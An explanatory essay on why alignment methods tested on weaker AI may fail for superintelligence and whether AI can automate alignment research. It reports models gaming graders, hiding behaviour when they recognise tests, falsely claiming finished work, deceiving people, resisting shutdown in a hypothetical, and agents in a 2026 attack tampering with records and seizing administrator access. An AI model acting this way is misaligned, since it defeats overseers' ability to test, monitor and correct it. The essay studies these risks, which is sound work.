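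Developers can measure whether a new training method makes a model more accurate on problems with known answers, but they can't measure whether a superintelligence's plan will still serve its owners in ten years. They could trust the plan, ask another AI to evaluate it, or wait to see how it turns out. Asking another AI helps only if that AI is already aligned, and waiting adds years that more staff or computing power can't remove.

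## Why success with weaker systems may not carry over to superintelligence

Developers can only practise alignment on the AI systems they have. A method that works on those systems might still fail on a superintelligence, and the developers might not get a chance to correct it. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers invent and test alignment methods on systems too weak to take control away from people.
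2. The methods eventually have to work on a system strong enough to do so.
3. Conditions differ between the two cases in ways that change how a system behaves.
4. If a method fails on the strong system, people may be unable to stop the system and start again.

If all four premises are true, developers need evidence beyond a long record of success with weaker systems before they build a superintelligence. Few people dispute the first two, assuming somebody does build one. People do disagree about how much the conditions differ, and about whether failures would show up while people can still fix them.

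### The first critical try

*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, is the best-known statement of the argument. It argues that training alone can't align a powerful AI, because the AI will face dangerous situations unlike any in its training. Yudkowsky contrasts alignment with ordinary science, where researchers have unlimited time and retries. He doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle, only that people are not on course to solve it by the "first critical try".

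A try at alignment is critical if the system is capable of taking control of the world. A company can test how a model behaves in a simulation where seizing power looks easy, but it can't run the same test with a real opportunity, because the model might actually take control.

Running more tests doesn't solve this problem if none of them gives the model a real opportunity to take over. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests). But that limit applies only to situations from the same pool as the tests, so it doesn't cover how often the model would use a real opportunity to take over if the pool contains none.

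Space engineers also get only one try, but they know a probe will face vacuum, cold and radiation, and can reproduce all of these on the ground. A probe also can't detect that it is in a test chamber and behave differently there.

MIRI expects developers to have little time to practise on systems close to the critical level. It again points to Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero went from random play to playing better than any human in three days. Language models have improved much more slowly, and developers have had years to study them. MIRI also expects weaker AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, so developers may not recognise the critical level when they reach it.

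There might be more than one try at alignment, though. The first system with any chance of taking over will probably have only a small chance, and if it attempts a takeover and fails, everyone will learn from it. A system that wants a high score on its current task has no reason to wait for better odds, but one with long-term plans would do better to behave well until it is likely to win. The argument that there is only one try is therefore strongest for patient systems, which would also give the least warning.

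### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

The third premise needs a reason to think good behaviour would change when a system becomes much more capable. Soares offers one in *A central AI alignment problem*. He thinks skills learned in training will carry over to new situations better than aims do.

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but the apes didn't eat or mate in order to have descendants. They ate because they were hungry. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. But their abilities carried over to tasks they had never been selected for, such as landing on the moon.

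Soares attributes the difference to what corrects each kind of mistake. Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. A model that reasons badly about bridges will make false predictions, and it can detect them even in situations far from its training. Suppose a model reasons well, but its goal is to get engineers to approve its bridges rather than to make the bridges safe. That goal won't make its predictions wrong, so improving its reasoning does nothing to change the goal.

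Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Later the AI becomes good at things far beyond its training, in what he calls a "sharp left turn". Its skills carry over but its willingness to be shut down does not, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve much. This could happen without recursive self-improvement, just as humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

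Evolution is only one example, and in some ways a poor one. Unlike natural selection, developers can look ahead, notice that a system's motives are off target and change the training, and Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. Apes also had no concept of reproductive fitness for selection to turn into a goal, whereas language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone trains them to act on it.

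That last point supports the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. A model that understands human intentions well might apply that understanding to tasks it cannot yet do. A review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI and how much it will act alone. It reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

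Experiments show that training can change behaviour far outside the situations it covers, but not always in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became immoral in general, giving dangerous advice and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was good news, because a little training in good behaviour might spread just as widely.

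In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. This model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on other graded tasks too. On ordinary requests it behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers made a request look like a graded task, it did things it otherwise refused to do.

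Zvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding exercises went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious people. Learned cheating therefore spread widely in one Anthropic experiment but stayed mostly within graded tasks in another. These results show that researchers can't yet predict how far a learned aim will spread, which a developer would need to do before building a superintelligence. They don't support a general rule that aims carry over worse than skills.

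Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably doubt him until it is too late. He says his mind could be changed by, among other things, a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AI that passes important levels of capability without a sharp left turn. Models have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics without any sudden collapse in their behaviour, which counts somewhat against him. But he was writing about systems able to reshape the world, and none exists yet.

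### Passing tests for the wrong reason

A model that optimises only for high scores will behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested. The more often it detects tests, the weaker a clean test record is as evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to be aligned or a score-seeker. An aligned model never cheats. A score-seeker never cheats when it recognises a test, and cheats 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, each test has a chance *f* of exposing it:

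f = 0.1 × (1 − q)

After *n* tests without any cheating, the probability that the model is a score-seeker is

P = (1 − f)^n / (1 + (1 − f)^n)

| Share of tests the score-seeker recognises | Probability it is a score-seeker after 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 27% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 48% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

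Suppose a model hides bad behaviour whenever it recognises a test. Testing still works very well if the model fails to recognise one test in ten. If the next model fails to recognise only one in a hundred, the company needs about ten times as many tests to be equally sure. If a model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the behaviour it hides. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at recognising tests, since it would know more than its testers about how real situations differ from invented ones.

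Today's models already recognise some tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, reported that models were increasingly aware of being tested and that this awareness could make them behave better. Test results therefore probably make models look somewhat better behaved than they are. This doesn't show that the models have hidden plans.

Some results are more encouraging. In *Ryan Greenblatt* (August 2026), Dwarkesh Patel points out to Greenblatt that Anthropic's models have become less willing to misbehave in its alignment audits, though not in every generation, even as the company greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Greenblatt replies that the models probably recognise most of these audits as tests. He still counts the better scores as good news, and says he would be more worried if they were getting worse. He would prefer audits that use tasks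 at the very limit of a model's ability, because he has seen the worst cheating there. Those tasks would have to get harder as models improve.

Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth compares this text to the scrap paper of a student doing mathematics. Models can leave things out of the text when they suspect that someone is watching, and they increasingly reason without writing anything down. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, became harder to monitor. This may simply be because a more capable model needs to write less, not because Astra is hiding anything. But one of the main ways to tell good motives from bad ones is getting worse as models improve, which is a bad sign for superintelligence.

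### What the incidents of 2026 show

Reward hacking dates back at least a decade. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which an AI playing a boat-racing game found that it could score more by circling in one corner and collecting bonuses than by finishing the race. Agents have since cheated by interfering with systems outside their task. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the agents also tampered with records and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running their evaluation, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

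Patel had not expected this behaviour. He had thought that training strengthens only the particular tricks a model uses during training, so a model would not learn to pursue a high score in general. Greenblatt says this was roughly true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which often wrote the expected answers directly into its programs. Later models seem to have learned more broadly to pursue whatever the grader will reward. In a test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos even tried to deceive a person outside the test to help it succeed, though the person was not fooled.

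The incidents are good evidence that current training can produce aims its developers didn't intend, and that models will act on those aims in ways nobody taught them. They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin's introduction, the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. Those are large differences, and Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) notes that an AI that wants only a high score might also stop once it has the score. But if the AI has to keep control of the grading system to keep its score, people who want that system back are a threat to it.

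Christiano calls the harm so far "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, but he thinks similar behaviour by much more powerful systems could be irreversible. According to Infobae, MIT Technology Review does not consider such behaviour dangerous yet, partly because a human researcher can still spot faked work.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This shows that alignment can already delay a product, since a leading company could not make its newest model behave well enough by the planned date. But it also shows that tests can still catch a badly behaved model and that a company will sometimes act on the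 result. It is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because a superintelligence might pass the same tests without being any better aligned.

When developers catch a model cheating and penalise it, the model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, according to Wiblin's summary of Christiano's view. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, compares the work to whack-a-mole, because a more sophisticated trick appears whenever someone fixes the last one. Greenblatt describes how this could get worse. Companies would build better detectors and train models against them, and some models would learn tricks that take longer to discover. If reviewers penalised cheating that they found months later, they would reward models for hiding it even longer.

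Patel asked why the model wouldn't learn to be honest, since honesty would also avoid the penalty. In some cases it might. Greenblatt predicted in early 2025 that cheating would become rarer while the worst cases became more extreme. He thinks events have roughly matched this, except for a recent rise in misbehaviour that he did not expect. A falling rate suggests that penalties work on most of the cheating people can see. But if the worst cases keep getting worse, the average is a poor guide to the risk from a superintelligence, because a single case could be catastrophic.

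### Evidence from theory and from inside the model

A team can make a more capable model by building one and seeing what it does, but if the argument so far is right, making an aligned superintelligence requires knowing what it will do before running it. That knowledge could come from a theory of how training produces aims, or from inspecting the model's internal workings to identify its aims. Neither method is ready, which is the main reason to expect this requirement to add years to the alignment lag.

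Christiano's Alignment Research Center works on theory as a backup in case today's methods fail. He expects RLHF to break down at some point and puts the centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

Inspection has made more visible progress. The start-up Goodfire uses "probes", small models that learn to recognise the internal activity associated with a concept, such as cheating. Booth reports that Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that cheating fell sharply when it made the probe's signal part of the reward, so that training favoured models that got the answer in the right way.

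Goodfire has so far tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and it expects the signals to become clearer in larger models. But a model penalised in training for one pattern of internal activity might learn to cheat using another, just as it might learn to hide cheating from a human reviewer. A deeper problem is that researchers check a probe by comparing its signal with known examples of cheating, and nobody has examples from a superintelligence. To trust the probe on a superintelligence, they would need to understand why it works, which again requires theory.

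A test takes days to run, but a theory of this kind might take many years of serial work. The added time depends on how different a superintelligence is from the systems developers can test.

### The case for small steps

Many people expect AI capability to rise in small steps, with each generation similar enough to the last that developers can fix each failure before they build the next model. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, whom Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes at length, compares alignment to aviation safety. Nobody has a general theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem. They also test in advance and build in backups, so they don't have to wait for a crash. Decker expects alignment to happen the same way, and doubts that researchers can find anything deep without working on the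 actual systems.

Aviation became very safe this way, but engineers had many crashes to learn from, and none stopped them from building the next aeroplane. Christiano and Greenblatt think that looking for cheating in AI systems sometimes makes it harder to find, which isn't true of metal fatigue in aircraft.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks Decker whether the method would work on him. He imagines Decker as the slave of slow, dim demons who beat him for every mistake and every escape attempt. Decker soon learns to behave perfectly. The demons, confident that he is harmless, then plan to make millions of copies of him and give them superhuman strength. The story shows how punishment can produce obedience without loyalty. But it assumes the main point in dispute, because Decker already has his own aims when the punishment starts, while training helps form an AI's aims.

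Patel's comparison with children avoids this problem. Parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and most children grow up honest instead of waiting until their parents are old to rob them. Greenblatt replies that children are born with social instincts and that AI goes through far more training that rewards results. Patel points out that AI also gets far more training in good behaviour than any child does, and that no parent can test a million copies of a child. Greenblatt says that, in his experience, AI models pretend to have finished work more often than his human colleagues do. Patel thinks this may just be a lack of ability, since a teenager with an impossible task might bluff too. But as Greenblatt answers, an aligned model that was struggling would say so, and greater ability alone would not make a model more honest about its failures.

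Neither of them considers the matter settled. Greenblatt can easily imagine that models will be well aligned by the time they take over AI research, and that they would then make their successors even better aligned, but he doesn't think developers are clearly on course for this.

The small-steps case also needs time between steps, and a rapid intelligence explosion would remove much of that time. Christiano thinks AI might make ten years of progress in one. The incidents of 2026 give an idea of how long people take to understand a failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay on the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and to hack other companies in July, and that the public learned only in August how serious it had been. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities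 Index, the best models improve by 3.5 points in three months. At ten times that pace, they would improve by 35 points, more than twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If investigators took three months to understand a failure, their findings would be about a long-obsolete system.

How quickly new models follow each other matters most for cheating that takes months to discover, which is also the kind that penalties may encourage. It matters much less for failures that show up immediately. If a new model refuses instructions on its first day, developers can fix the problem before they train another. People would probably also understand less of what they were checking. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow soon, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board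 member says* (2026).

Slow progress would not remove the problem entirely. At some point a system that can't take over is followed by one that can, and even a small increase in ability may be enough to make that difference. If the earlier system behaved well because it was aligned, its successor probably will too, but if the reason was that it couldn't take over, its record gives no grounds for trusting the successor. Slower progress gives researchers more time to find out which explanation is true, but their current tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

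This leaves a wide range of reasonable views, many less bleak than MIRI's expectation of extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He takes current research seriously, having helped to invent debate as a method of supervision. Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he puts the actual risk lower because he doesn't expect them to do so. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. In November he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

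Christiano's estimates depend heavily on how fast AI improves. This emphasis on speed fits the evidence better than the claim that current methods are bound to fail at some level of capability. Developers have fixed many of the failures they found, but often took months to do it. In an intelligence explosion, they would have to find and fix failures many times faster, so AI would have to do most of the work.

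## Whether AI systems could do the alignment research in time

Most leading developers expect AI to do the alignment research. A company would align a system about as good at research as a person, then have many copies of it work out how to align a slightly more capable successor. The successor would do the same for the next system, and so on up to superintelligence. People would only have to align the first system themselves and check each step after that.

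Christiano doesn't see a better plan yet. According to Patel's summary of their interview, he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this route. He thinks a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder to align than a superintelligence. Anyone who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore align this system first and get its help. People might be able to align this system even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own. This is a good reason to try the plan, but it also has to work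 quickly, and people have to be able to tell whether it has worked.

### From Superalignment to an automated AI researcher

OpenAI publicly adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on vast amounts of computing power. It would use AI to help supervise the automated researcher's training and to search it for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince other experts.

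OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that by its own measurements the company had built the intern, and that it expected to have the full researcher by March 2028. The intern can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) explains that the full researcher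 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated *alignment* researcher, while OpenAI now wants an AI researcher of any kind, which it says "can also be" an alignment researcher. Such a system would also speed up capability work. The schedule has also slipped. The team was supposed to solve the whole problem by July 2027, but OpenAI now expects the automated researcher, which was only the first step in the team's plan, eight months after that.

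OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach fully self-improving AI that stays aligned. Even its AI intern needs a lot of help. On tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful attempts over six months. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose alignment needs *A* years of work at today's pace and superintelligence needs *C*. If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of *a* and capability research by a factor of *c*, then

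lag = A/a − C/c

or zero, if the result is negative. The table uses invented values of A = 10 and C = 2.

| What AI does | Alignment takes | Superintelligence takes | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 10 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Speeds up both fivefold | 2 years | 0.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Speeds up capability fivefold, alignment twofold | 5 years | 0.4 years | 4.6 years |
| Speeds up alignment fivefold, capability twofold | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
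| Speeds up both fivefold, except for one year of human review | 2.8 years | 0.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Speeds up both fivefold, but alignment waits a year until people trust the AI | 3 years | 0.4 years | 2.6 years |

If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, the lag becomes much shorter, but alignment still takes five times as long as capability. To remove the lag, AI would have to speed up alignment five times as much as capability.

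The lag depends far more on *a* than on *c*. By speeding up capability research, AI can add at most two years to the lag, because superintelligence was only two years away to begin with. Faster capability research is dangerous because it brings the deadline forward. In the second row, superintelligence is possible in five months, and its builders would then have to hold back for another 19 months while alignment research caught up.

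The last two rows show delays that the formula leaves out. People may need a fixed amount of time to review the results, and they may have to establish that the AI's research is trustworthy before using it. Both delays are smaller for capability teams, because they can check much of their work with benchmarks.

The formula also treats the speed-ups as constant, although AI will probably help most near the end. Suppose capability research gets no faster, and AI speeds up alignment fivefold, but starting only six months before superintelligence. Alignment then takes 3.2 years instead of two, and the lag is 1.2 years instead of zero. *A* could also grow if researchers discover new kinds of failure. And where research steps must happen one after another, extra copies of an AI help much less than one that thinks faster.

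### Two experiments with the same model

Some of the best evidence that *a* could be large comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write a short paper describing a training method, and try the method for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks. It gave a zero if any benchmark failed to improve, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

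In all ten cases, the agents found a method that reduced the bad behaviour, even on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, the methods did not eliminate the behaviour. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the agents closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each of them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the people.

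In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is the kind of step the whole plan relies on. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace.

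Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that no benchmark can score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other concerned how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that the data have changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

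The human experts gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

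Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both main experiments. It did very well when a program could score each attempt, and badly when it had to decide for itself what a good answer would be. The value of *a* may therefore depend mostly on how much of alignment research a program can score. If that share is 60%, and AI does it almost instantly while the rest continues at its old pace, the whole job would go only 2.5 times as fast, so ten years of work would still take four years.

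### Mistakes that nobody notices

An automated researcher could also produce alignment work that looks right but is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at UK AISI, argues that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the AI fails to find a solution, people will know they have to stop, but if it finds a false one, they may go ahead and build a misaligned system.

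The paper describes the plan as a chain. Agent N and its human colleagues estimate how likely it is that Agent N+1 is pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps assess Agent N+2. A wrong estimate at any stage would put a misaligned system in charge of checking its successor. Subtler errors can spread too. If an agent invents a flawed measure of honesty, the flaw affects every later study that uses the measure.

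Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to cause a disaster, so alignment researchers have to judge how well honesty tests and experiments on weaker models predict what it would do. People in other sciences often misjudge indirect evidence like this. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory showed they were wrong. In alignment, researchers might not discover their mistake until a misaligned system has been released.

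A large body of research can also prove less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Agent N writes ten papers, each using a method with a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned successor. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and fail if it is false, a 5% chance that the theory is false means at least a 5% chance that all ten are wrong. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions because they have the same training.

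Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, but reviewers have more experience of recognising them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to another model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent just as the errors become more serious.

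A large volume of alignment research by AI systems, even with no visible errors, is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. This is not a reason to leave alignment to people, who may be far too slow.

### Starting with the work that people can check

Carlsmith replies that people could start by automating the research that is easiest to check, then use it to make the rest easier to check. He distinguishes between work with a numerical score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that people can only evaluate by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments, because scientists have a good record of judging experiments in other fields. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of tests to find out which methods help people judge conceptual work.

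For example, researchers could train an AI without showing it some recent results in string theory, a difficult branch of physics. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the AI's help, using debate or another method of supervision. Because specialists already know the answers, the researchers could see which methods led the physicists to them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find the mistakes.

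UK AISI's researchers propose similar experiments, with tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. They and Carlsmith agree on much of what to do next, but differ more on how far the results would generalise. A method could work on every question whose answer somebody knows and still fail on one that nobody can answer, and no experiment of this kind can rule that out. UK AISI's researchers also doubt that existing methods can correctly combine many pieces of related evidence, which any overall judgement about safety would require.

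Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that this difficulty isn't unique to alignment. Companies also want AI to design business strategies and cure diseases, and they will have to learn how to check that work too, so pressure to solve the problem would come from the whole economy. But he concedes that companies may automate sciences such as biology only after most of an intelligence explosion is over.

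### Whether the AI would do honest work

An automated researcher might also cheat or deliberately do bad work. Chen and colleagues checked the records of all 1,601 methods that their agents tried and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 was a method that the researchers reported as their best.

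This is reassuring about these agents on tasks with clear rules, but the monitor could count only the cheating it noticed, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Models behave worse on impossible tasks. UK AISI's paper cites company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding problems and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished them 29% of the time. An AI aligning its successor may well face a problem it can't solve, and these figures suggest it might report success anyway.

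Deliberate sabotage is harder to guard against, because a saboteur would choose the errors least likely to be noticed, or withhold its best ideas. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were plotting in this way. He also argued that an AI could do useful experiments without long-term goals of its own. If an AI turned out to be plotting, developers might still use it for work they could check very thoroughly. He finds that prospect frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

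As the previous section explained, developers may need a theory of how training produces aims before they can trust a superintelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise unless more powerful AI helps. If he is right, developers may need help with the theory from an AI that they cannot yet trust. They could avoid this problem if people could check the theory themselves, as they can check a mathematical proof. But UK AISI's researchers warn that an AI's solution might involve arguments that no human can follow.

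### Who stays in charge

Critics say the plan amounts to handing control to AI, which they call "handoverism". According to thezvi, Leike rejects the claim that AI researchers have quietly agreed to this. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. In his version, aligned AIs help people monitor other AIs and stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. It would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

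Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls AI an "incredibly valuable tool" for alignment research but warns that people may not be able to trust its work. His company has said it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. thezvi replies that these leaders reject handing the work over to AI but have no workable alternative except not building superintelligence at all.

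Carlsmith points out that an AI can do expert research without anyone handing over control. People could let it work at full speed, review the results as they come in, and step in only when they see a problem. This seems workable while reviewers can keep up. Once they can't, the company has to slow the research to their pace or leave some of it unchecked. In the simple model, slowing the research lowers *a*, while leaving some unchecked makes the aligned date depend on whether the AI was trustworthy all along.

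### Whether capability would speed up more

The same automated researchers can also make AI more capable. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than other skills, which suggests that *c* will be larger than *a*. He also warns that alignment may not keep up with general intelligence.

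Alignment research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. According to Pachocki, most of OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment, including RLHF, has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Some of an automated alignment researcher's work would therefore also bring superintelligence closer.

However, there is a good argument that adding thousands of AI researchers should help alignment research more than capability research, if most alignment experiments need little computing power. Capability research is short of chips for experiments, so extra AI labour speeds it up only partly. Alignment research has far fewer people, and each of Chen and colleagues' experiments needed one chip for half an hour. But Chen and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would need many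 such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

Fear of misaligned systems could also slow capability research. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on developers' confidence that they can monitor their models, and OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. If companies refused to train a stronger model until they could monitor it, capability research could advance only as fast as alignment research allowed.

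The speed-ups also depend on how companies divide their automated researchers and chips between alignment and capability. Giving alignment a larger share raises *a*, and taking resources away from capability lowers *c*. OpenAI promised to do something like this in 2023 and, according to Fortune's sources, did not. It will face the choice again if it builds an automated researcher that could work on either problem.

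## How long the lag might be, and what a slowdown could buy

A company that can't align its next system in time could move more researchers to alignment, or it could build the system later. How much later depends on the alignment lag. Only a few people have tried to estimate it, and most of them did so while arguing for or against a slowdown.

No survey or forecasting site seems to have asked when aligned superintelligence will arrive, so there is no median forecast, only the opinions of individuals and small groups. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will do every task better than people, and Metaculus asks how long superintelligence will take after weakly general AI. Neither asks whether the machines will do what people intend. Such a forecast would be hard to settle, because people might be unable to tell whether a superintelligence was aligned even after it was built.

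### Estimates from none to many years

People who expect ordinary engineering to keep pace with AI in effect expect no lag. Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety, is one of them. Boaz Barak of OpenAI comes fairly close to this view, since his plan, according to thezvi, relies on improving today's methods step by step. But the plan also needs a limit on the pace of AI, so he expects a lag unless somebody slows capability progress.

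In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in September that if a slowdown gave developers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he says, about how training goes wrong.

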